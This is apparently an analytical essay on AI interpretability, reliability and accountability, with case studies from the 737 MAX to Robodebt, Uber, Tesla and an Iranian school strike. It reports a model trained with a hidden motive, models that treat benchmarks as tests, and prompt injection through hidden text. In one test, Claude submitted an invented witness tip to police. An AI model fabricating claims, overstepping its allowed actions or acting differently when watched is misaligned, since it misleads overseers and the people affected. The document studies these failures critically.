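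The model's account does not describe how it added 36 and 59, but it is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, because anyone can carry the 1 and check. By contrast, MYCIN's trace accurately showed how it reached its conclusions but gave no justification. An investigator could therefore ask doctors to judge whether an LLM's stated reasons support its advice, without assuming that those reasons produced it.

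Tracing can sometimes also show how a model reached a medical answer. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The trace included features that represent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although nobody had mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. This is better evidence than a written explanation because changing the suspected cause changed the answer.

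The pregnancy example was a simple textbook case. In another example, a tired man had swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers couldn't tell from the trace whether the model had considered the two likely diagnoses. They got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand the trace for a question of only a few dozen words.

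### What tracing could do by late 2026

Researchers have since sped up parts of this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a method in which an LLM labels the features in a trace, a slow job that people used to do by hand.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method whose results are easier to read. One copy of a model turns the numbers inside the network at a given moment into ordinary text. A second copy tries to recover the numbers from the text alone, and training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

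Anthropic tested the new method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor with the method but without the training data identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motive at least 85% of the time.

The decoded text can also be false. In one case it contained a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training can't rule this out, because it rewards text that identifies the numbers, even if the text describes them incorrectly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark can lead a reader to the right book without accurately describing its contents. Anthropic looks for themes that recur in the decoded text and tries to confirm them by other methods.

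Tracing can reveal a cause, and experiments can then confirm it, but finding no problem doesn't show that a model is safe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a stand-in model, studied in place of the original, may produce the same answers by different means. The original could therefore contain deception even if researchers find no sign of it in the stand-in. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think their own method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation. Building one kind of stand-in for a model with 9 billion weights can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues consider the largest models out of reach.

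### Why the next answer may differ

Even a perfect explanation of one answer wouldn't tell a parent what the model will answer next time, because an LLM can respond differently to the same question. At each step, the network gives a score, z, to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called the temperature, T, determines how the scores become probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(z/T) ÷ (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

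The program then draws a token at random. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, "wait" with a score of 2 and "give" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks "wait" 73% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The chosen token affects the scores for the next one, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer.

A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because servers process many customers' requests together and tiny rounding errors can depend on how the requests are grouped. Engineers can prevent this, though doing so usually slows the system, and Kroll would expect them to do it where it matters.

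Lindsey and colleagues had the model with the hidden motive finish one response about law schools 50 times, and the answers varied widely. In 42% of the runs, it told the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it told them to vote. Most models are less erratic than this one, which Anthropic had trained to behave oddly.

In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave ordinary models the correct data for questions about places, then had a confident user contradict it. Whether a model accepted the user's claim could change from one run to the next, even among the largest models tested, so one test run is weak evidence of how a model will behave. If an answer is dangerous 10% of the time, five test runs will all look safe 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

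Small changes in wording can also affect an LLM's answers. Healey and colleagues found this when they added phrases containing medical information to questions about a child's high glucose. In 2025 Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues changed patients' messages in ways that should have made no medical difference, such as adding typing errors and extra spaces. The changes made four LLMs 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home.

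The model behind a service may also change without the user noticing. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, about the same as guessing. Young had to consider the same explanation for the changed score of a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, in 2026. Kasneci and Kasneci add that a system which stores notes from earlier conversations can change its behaviour without an update. A hospital can avoid both problems by running a fixed version that doesn't store notes, but it would then have to arrange for corrections itself.

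Tests may also fail to predict behaviour in real use. When Anthropic applied its text-decoding method to Claude, it found signs that the model was treating the task as a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. These figures are rough, since the decoded text can be wrong. If they are approximately right, a regulator can't assume that a model will behave with patients as it did in an evaluation.

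### Plain-language instructions as rules

Organisations that use LLMs usually control them with written rules. A hospital might begin every conversation with the instruction "Never advise insulin before asking about the last dose." This rule has an author, anyone can read it, and it takes seconds to edit. But the model receives it as more text, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely. No inference engine applies the rule, so it can't block an unsafe answer as the fixed rules in Sarkar's insulin controller can.

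Any other text in the model's input can also interfere with the hospital's instruction. According to Kasneci and Kasneci, many AI systems do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, so a sentence hidden in a web page or a scanned letter can act as a command. They recommend that the model only propose actions and that a separate program decide which to allow.

How often models obey an instruction depends on the instruction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports results for an instruction to stay faithful to a source document. The researchers classified the written reasoning of three models on sources they labelled "opposing". DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful 81.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65.1% of its chains of thought. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it.

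A model may be right to depart from a source that is false, but a hospital that asked for a summary of its own new treatment protocol would want to make that judgement itself. A reviewer who saw only Claude's reasoning, and not the original instruction, would probably think it responsible and might not realise that the model had switched to a different task. None of the three models is among the newest, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

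### Looking for a warning before the error

To stop an LLM's mistake, somebody has to notice it before it takes effect. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) looked for a warning sign inside the network that would appear before the model settled on a wrong answer.

In one test question, the model had to take 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply by the number of steps taken so far. The intended answer was 36. A misleading version of the prompt redefined "step" so that the model would answer 48. Ruddell measured how abruptly the network's internal state changed as the model wrote, and checked whether this measure rose sharply when the model was working towards the wrong answer.

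In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, the warning signal jumped at token 37, and the model settled on 48 at token 94. Generating the 57 tokens in between takes one to two seconds on an ordinary graphics card, which is long enough for a program to block an action but not for a person to review it. Mistral-7B-Instruct settled on 48 at token 10 with no jump beforehand, and there was no warning in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct either. Ruddell calls this lack of warning "silent commitment failure". The other three models in the study followed the test instructions too poorly to be assessed.

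Phi-3's warning was reliable only when the program always chose the most likely token. At a temperature of 0.7, the jump that serves as the warning appeared in 17 of 50 runs (34%). The model settled on an answer in 48 runs, 31 of them without warning. How easy a model is to govern can therefore depend on how its tokens are chosen.

Ruddell also tested whether models could correct an error once told about it. Mistral could, but nothing in its internal state indicated when it needed correcting. In the study's rule-following tests, three small models all followed procedures with several steps, but none could adopt a new rule partway through a task.

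The study has serious limits:

- The largest model had 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have.
- Ruddell produced the errors with misleading prompts. A model that answered 48 was following the definition it had been given, so it may have shown no sign of conflict because it was obeying. Ordinary mistakes might look different.
- Ruddell has not published the formula for the measure, and sells assessments based on the method.
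- The paper attributes the warning signal to a model's initial training. But the comparison behind this claim used a version of Phi-3 that had already learned to follow instructions and a version of Mistral that had not, so the later training could also explain the difference.
- According to the paper's abstract, prompts with extra checks made one model worse. The results show one model improving and two staying the same, and Ruddell judged the improvement informally.

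The study is reasonable evidence that one small model sometimes gives a usable warning, but it doesn't show how common silent errors are in models that hospitals might use. Some systems don't need a warning from inside the network because a separate program can check the finished output, as in Sarkar's controller. An internal warning would be most valuable for free-form advice, where no such check exists.

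### Questioning and re-running a model

Investigators can examine an LLM's decision in ways they can't examine a doctor's. An LLM will respond to almost any follow-up question, such as which fact would have changed its advice, while MYCIN answered only a few fixed types. An LLM's logs can also contain all of its input and output. Most importantly, investigators can rerun the LLM from just before the decision with one detail changed, whereas a doctor can't forget the outcome and see the same patient for the first time.

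The model generates follow-up answers afterwards, so they need the same caution as its account of addition, but an investigator can test them. Suppose the model says it advised insulin because the child's glucose was 310. The investigator could change the 310 to 180 and run the case 100 times. If the model still advised insulin just as often, the explanation would be false or at least badly incomplete. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish such testable explanations from stories that merely rationalise an outcome.

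Re-running can also expose an influence missing from the model's explanation. Suppose the file contained a letter in which a consultant called the child's symptoms harmless. The investigator could run the case 200 times with the letter and 200 times without it. If the dangerous advice appeared in 60% of the first set and 10% of the second, the letter influenced the advice, whether or not the chain of thought included it. The planted-hint experiments work similarly and don't require access to the weights.

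Such a result describes how the model tends to behave, but a court must also decide what happened on one occasion. In this example, 100 runs with the letter would produce about 60 dangerous answers, about 10 of which would have occurred without it. If the letter never prevented a dangerous answer, the chance that it caused the one in the child's case is about 50 in 60, or 83%. Few investigators could calculate such a probability for something that may have influenced a doctor.

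However, the method covers only the changes someone thinks to try, and nobody can try every way of describing a sick child. The investigator also needs the exact version of the model, its settings, its instructions and every document it retrieved. If the provider has withdrawn that version, or the hospital kept only the final answer, the investigator may have to rely on a different model's explanation of why the first might have given that answer.

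## Who answered after harm: cases with written rules and cases with learned behaviour

All of those methods depend on somebody keeping the evidence and being willing to hand it over. Six real cases show how much this can vary. Four questions apply to each: was there a record, could anyone find the cause, who had to answer for the harm, and did anyone correct the fault?

Boeing's 737 MAX and Australia's Robodebt scheme followed written rules. An Uber test car, a Tesla and Anthropic's model Claude relied on learned behaviour. In the sixth case, a missile strike on a school in Iran, the role of AI is still in dispute. Each written-rule case involved one short rule rather than an expert system with an inference engine, so both should have been easier to understand than MYCIN. Robodebt, an administrative scheme for recovering welfare payments, was also not a safety-critical system in the usual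 sense.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. Its rule was roughly that if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS would tilt the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees to bring the nose down. If the angle was still too steep five seconds after the pilots corrected the tilt, MCAS would do this again.

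The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* describes the same sequence on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

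Because the flight recorders survived and the rule was simple, Boeing and the FAA knew within weeks of the first crash that MCAS had played a part. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened three months after the analysis.

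Boeing had evidence of the danger in 2012. CBS News reports that in a simulator test that year, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot would have about 1.1 degrees of tilt to correct after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. Six internal reports mentioned the test result, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers, and the FAA's rules didn't require it to.

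Boeing also hid the MCAS software from the pilots who had to deal with its errors, so a readable rule couldn't help them. KSL's *US House report* quotes congressional investigators who accused the company of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS".

The correction to MCAS was easy to check. The software now compares both sensors, stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. The Lion Air sensors differed by about 21 degrees, so the new software would have stayed off.

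Holding anyone responsible for the deaths was harder. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* shows that the committee blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and $1.77 billion of that went to airlines. The only person tried was a technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA for Boeing, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

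### Robodebt

Australia calculates many welfare payments from what a person earns each fortnight, but its tax office holds annual figures. The Robodebt scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that made the person's past benefits look too high, the government demanded the difference back.

Suppose, for illustration, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. A student works for half the year, earning $1,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses the job and correctly receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have been overpaid by $200 in each of the 13 when she received the benefit. She gets a demand for $2,600 that she does not owe.

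The fault is visible in the formula. Peter Whiteford, a policy researcher who reported to the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people with irregular hours, especially students, because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, produced inaccurate results and didn't comply with the law on calculating income.

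The Australian government used Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

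People did notice the error, and some challenged it successfully. Community Legal Centres Australia says that many tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging while the scheme was running. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal them, so no court ruled on the scheme as a whole. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but it took a Federal Court case in 2019 to end the practice.

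The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) lists more than 958,000 government documents and 115 witnesses. The formula was easy to understand, but the commission needed this evidence to find out who had known that the scheme was unlawful and what they had done about it.

The Australian government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion in 2020, mostly by refunding or cancelling debts, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, though the government couldn't discipline those who had already left. The royal commission referred several people for possible civil or criminal action and named them in a sealed chapter. Australia's anti-corruption commission declined to investigate six of the referrals, but reversed that decision in 2025.

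### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed to take over in an emergency, was behind the wheel.

The record of this crash was excellent. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported from the preliminary findings that the car had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. Even at the impact speed of 39 miles per hour, a car travels about 105 metres in six seconds and can stop in less than a quarter of that distance, so the software had plenty of time to stop the car after the sensors detected her.

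WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* explains that the software kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and a pedestrian, and that its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The full federal investigation report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how this prevented the car from braking. Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but engineers had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. That left 0.2 seconds to respond. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

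The missing category, the discarded positions, the one-second delay and the disabled brakes were all human decisions that investigators could find in the design. Nobody had to explain from a network's weights why the labels kept changing. If Uber had corrected any one of several of these decisions, the car might well have slowed down despite the uncertain labels.

NTSB investigators found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's looking at her phone during the trip instead of watching the road. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of safety drivers among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

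Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and gave little explanation. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Only Vasquez faced charges, most likely because her case was much simpler. Killing someone while looking at a phone at the wheel fits a familiar offence, and a camera inside the car had filmed her. Uber's failures came from many people, and it was less clear which law they had broken. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, reports that the NTSB afterwards urged regulators to require safety plans from companies before they tested such cars on public roads. Without that requirement, Uber could test there with very little safety planning and not break a specific rule.

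Uber suspended its tests and left Arizona. According to KQED, about 300 people, including backup drivers, lost their jobs as a result. The company later resumed testing elsewhere with two operators, with the Volvo's own braking switched on and without the one-second delay. It sold its self-driving business in 2020.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

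The difficulty in this case was obtaining the record of what the car's software had detected, which the car had sent to Tesla shortly after the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla told the victims' lawyers it couldn't find the data. They hired a specialist, who recovered a copy from the car's computer, and Tesla then acknowledged that its own servers had held the data too. The company said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. Either way, without an unusually skilled expert, the jury would have had less evidence.

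The jury did not need to decide why the neural network that interpreted the camera images had failed to stop the car. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury's view was that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer called the name "Autopilot" misleading. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have prevented the system from working outside the conditions it was meant for (its operational design domain). A jury can understand these claims from a manual, an advertisement and a map.

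Carscoops quotes Tesla's reply that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." Tesla also pointed out that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million as punishment, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

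Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber filed a brief in July asking the court to vacate the verdict, and three states have also supported Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, as a fallback, the states asked the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million. The best example of a court holding the maker of a learned system to account may therefore be overturned or reduced.

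Tesla had meanwhile recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after a separate federal investigation, to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The clearest recent case involving an LLM hurt no one, but it shows how long an error can go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 visited random web pages, made up example tasks and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder, and on 18 July the model filled in the form as though it were a witness.

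Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the model's tip, which includes a claim to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. If detectives had taken the tip seriously, they might have wasted time or questioned an innocent person.

The police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip, but neither knew about it at first. The police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had it in its test logs but didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The company told the police on 7 October and published its findings on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

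Part of the cause is easy to find in the model's instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything "destructive", but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model therefore had to determine whether a false murder tip was "destructive", and it evidently got this wrong or didn't assess it.

It is less clear why the model invented a witness. Anthropic explains most of the incidents it disclosed that day as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. That doesn't fit the tip well, because nothing seems to have blocked the model. A simpler guess is that it chose "submit a tip" as its example task and filled the form with plausible text, as it might have done in an exercise. Anthropic could test this by re-running the model on a copy of the page.

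Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company notified every affected government agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. Fortune reports calls for more regulation but mentions no penalty. Nearly everything the public knows about why the tip was sent comes from Anthropic, the company responsible for it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this information, but it also chose what to include.

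Anthropic is changing how it trains its models, and has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a United Nations count of 157 deaths and that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

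The US military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that combines AI with other software. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

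*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal review. Officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, but the headline mentions only AI. If an old list still showed the school as a military building, a written rule that selected targets from that list would have led to the same mistake. The important question is then why nobody checked the list, and staffing cuts might explain that better than any property of the software.

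Nobody outside the government can settle this, because the findings are secret. The Pentagon began its investigation in March, and in July members of Congress demanded that it release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the results were still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike killed the children.

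### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human can absorb the blame for a machine when the whole system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology but harms someone who had only limited control over it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly inexperienced pilots held the nose too high until the aircraft stalled. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

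Elish traces part of the blame to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. But people who have spent hours watching a machine are bad at taking over suddenly, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

She doesn't think this happens in every accident. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. The operators couldn't have seen that anything was wrong, the machine had clearly failed to do what its designers intended, and inquiries had gone on for months before the public heard about it. A crumple zone is more likely when an accident becomes famous at once, the machine did what it was designed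 to do, and a person nearby could apparently have stopped it.

The Tempe crash meets most of these conditions. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Elish wrote her paper before the prosecution ended, and the outcome fits her prediction. But it was reasonable to blame Vasquez, because watching the road was her job and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The distortion is that nobody else was prosecuted, although Uber had decided to rely on one bored person as its last safeguard.

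Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, which would have put him in the same position. The jury instead divided the responsibility, which suggests that the human operator doesn't inevitably take all the blame when victims can afford to sue and their lawyers can get the data. If the appeal court reverses the verdict, the outcome will be much closer to the one in Tempe.

The design of the 737 MAX made pilots a moral crumple zone, since Boeing counted on them to correct MCAS within seconds. After the first crash, the company stressed that crews already had a procedure for a tail surface that moved by itself, and some American politicians questioned the foreign pilots' training. This focus on the pilots became hard to maintain after a second crew died in the same way and Boeing's documents became public. MCAS was a handwritten rule, so operators can become a moral crumple zone even when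 a system has no learned behaviour.

Elish's idea of the crumple zone is less useful for the other three cases. Robodebt had removed most of the officials who used to check debts, so there was hardly any operator to blame. Instead, the victims bore the burden of finding old payslips to prove they owed nothing. No human was operating Claude in its test either, and people criticised Anthropic directly. In the Minab case, the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision. That may well be true, but it leaves open how much control the person had. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds, based on old images, may be a crumple zone. Blaming "AI" could equally protect the commanders who cut the staff, an example of what Nissenbaum calls the computer as scapegoat.

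### How much opacity mattered

| Case | Record | Cause | Who faced consequences | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Flight recorders and company documents | Clear within weeks | Boeing paid; no one convicted | Effective, but after a second crash |
| Robodebt | Vast, but mostly private until the inquiry | Visible in the formula | Government paid; 12 officials found in breach | Ended after more than four years |
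| Uber | Detailed vehicle data | Published after 20 months | Safety driver convicted; Uber settled | Design changes, then sale of the business |
| Tesla | Incomplete until experts recovered it | Contested in court | Driver settled; Tesla found 33% responsible, under appeal | Recall to strengthen warnings |
| Claude's tip | Logs that nobody checked for 72 days | Partly explained | Public criticism of Anthropic | Internet access off; new training |
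| Minab | Unpublished | Disputed | No public finding | Unknown |

Secrecy did the most damage. It has kept the public from learning the cause of the Minab strike, nearly deprived the Benavides jury of important evidence, and left 737 MAX pilots unaware of a system that could kill them. Weak monitoring explains the delay over Claude's tip, since the log was complete but nobody checked it promptly. Organisations also ignored evidence they already had, including Boeing's simulator test, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes, and the warning from the Australian government's lawyers.

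The models' opacity left smaller gaps. It isn't clear why Uber's network kept changing its classification of Herzberg, or why Claude invented a witness. Neither gap prevented anyone from identifying the responsible company or the decisions that had allowed the harm. In these cases, Kroll and Bryson seem right that people and documents provide most of what a forum needs.

Six chosen cases cannot show how often opacity blocks accountability. Even if the three cases of learned behaviour were a random sample, and opacity had blocked accountability in none of them, the true share could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The sample is also far from random, since these cases are well known partly because somebody managed to investigate them. If a learned system gives thousands of patients slightly worse treatment and nobody can see a pattern, there may never be a case to study.

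Opacity made a bigger difference to the corrections. Anyone can check the new MCAS rule against the Lion Air readings, but inspecting a retrained Claude can't confirm that it will never again pose as a witness. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access is easier to trust, because a model without a connection can't submit a form, whatever it has learned.

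## What regulators and courts ask for in place of readable rules

When Uber tested its cars in Tempe, no specific rule set out what evidence of safety it had to produce. Regulators are now writing such rules for learned systems, and the EU has changed what an injured person must prove in court. The main rules require manufacturers to supply evidence, but none requires anyone to be able to read a network's weights.

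### Learning assurance for aircraft

DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements, but this tracing doesn't extend to a neural network's weights, and European regulators accept that they need something else. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of Asian and Pacific authorities that conventional requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

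EASA has set out its alternative in two documents, neither final. NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. In a draft concept paper of June 2026, EASA added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

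A concept paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can make such guidance a condition of approval. Its 2022 special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, required applicants to show that they met each applicable objective in a guidance document.

The central idea is learning assurance. Three engineers from aircraft and avionics companies, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give EASA's 2024 definition. The developer must take planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new inputs. In practice, the developer has to:

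1. Declare the conditions in which the system should work.
2. Collect training and test data that represent those conditions, keep the two sets separate, and record where the data came from.
3. Train the model before it enters service.
4. Test it on the separate data and calculate a limit on how much worse it might do on inputs it has never met.
5. Show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one that came out of training.

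An auditor can then trace a version of the model back to its data and training run. The trace shows how the weights were produced, but it doesn't link any weight to a requirement. EASA also rules out learning during operation for now, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, so developers have to introduce changes as documented updates. Winfield accepts this arrangement too.

### The declared domain as a substitute for traceability

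EASA wants evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the June draft, reports that EASA calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability.

When a manufacturer has declared the conditions in which its system works, regulators and courts know whom to question after an accident, and nobody has to explain the model's weights. Suppose the manufacturer of a runway-finding camera declares that it works in daylight when visibility is at least five kilometres. If an aircraft using it crashes in fog, investigators will ask why the crew was relying on the camera outside those conditions. If the aircraft crashes on a clear afternoon, the manufacturer has to account for evidence that was wrong or incomplete.

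But a declared domain is much weaker than a traced requirement, because it doesn't show that any particular output inside the domain is right. Suppose the camera's performance depends on six conditions, such as distance, angle and light, and engineers divide each into ten ranges, giving a million combinations. By the 3/n formula, showing a failure rate below 1% in every combination would take 300 flawless tests of each, or 300 million in total. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) therefore calls statistical testing alone insufficient and turns to formal proofs like those for the early ACAS Xu networks.

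A developer can also leave out a condition that matters. The researchers who trained an agent on CoinRun could have described the game's levels in detail without thinking to mention that the coin was always on the right. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about how an aircraft operates into evidence about a network.

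For now, EASA's main protection is to keep learned systems out of functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its initial policy, which excludes AI components at levels A and B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. Some of the software in ACAS Xa must meet level B, so this policy would prevent a neural network from replacing that software. American and European engineers are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, but its first version also goes no higher than level C. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists the standard as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026.

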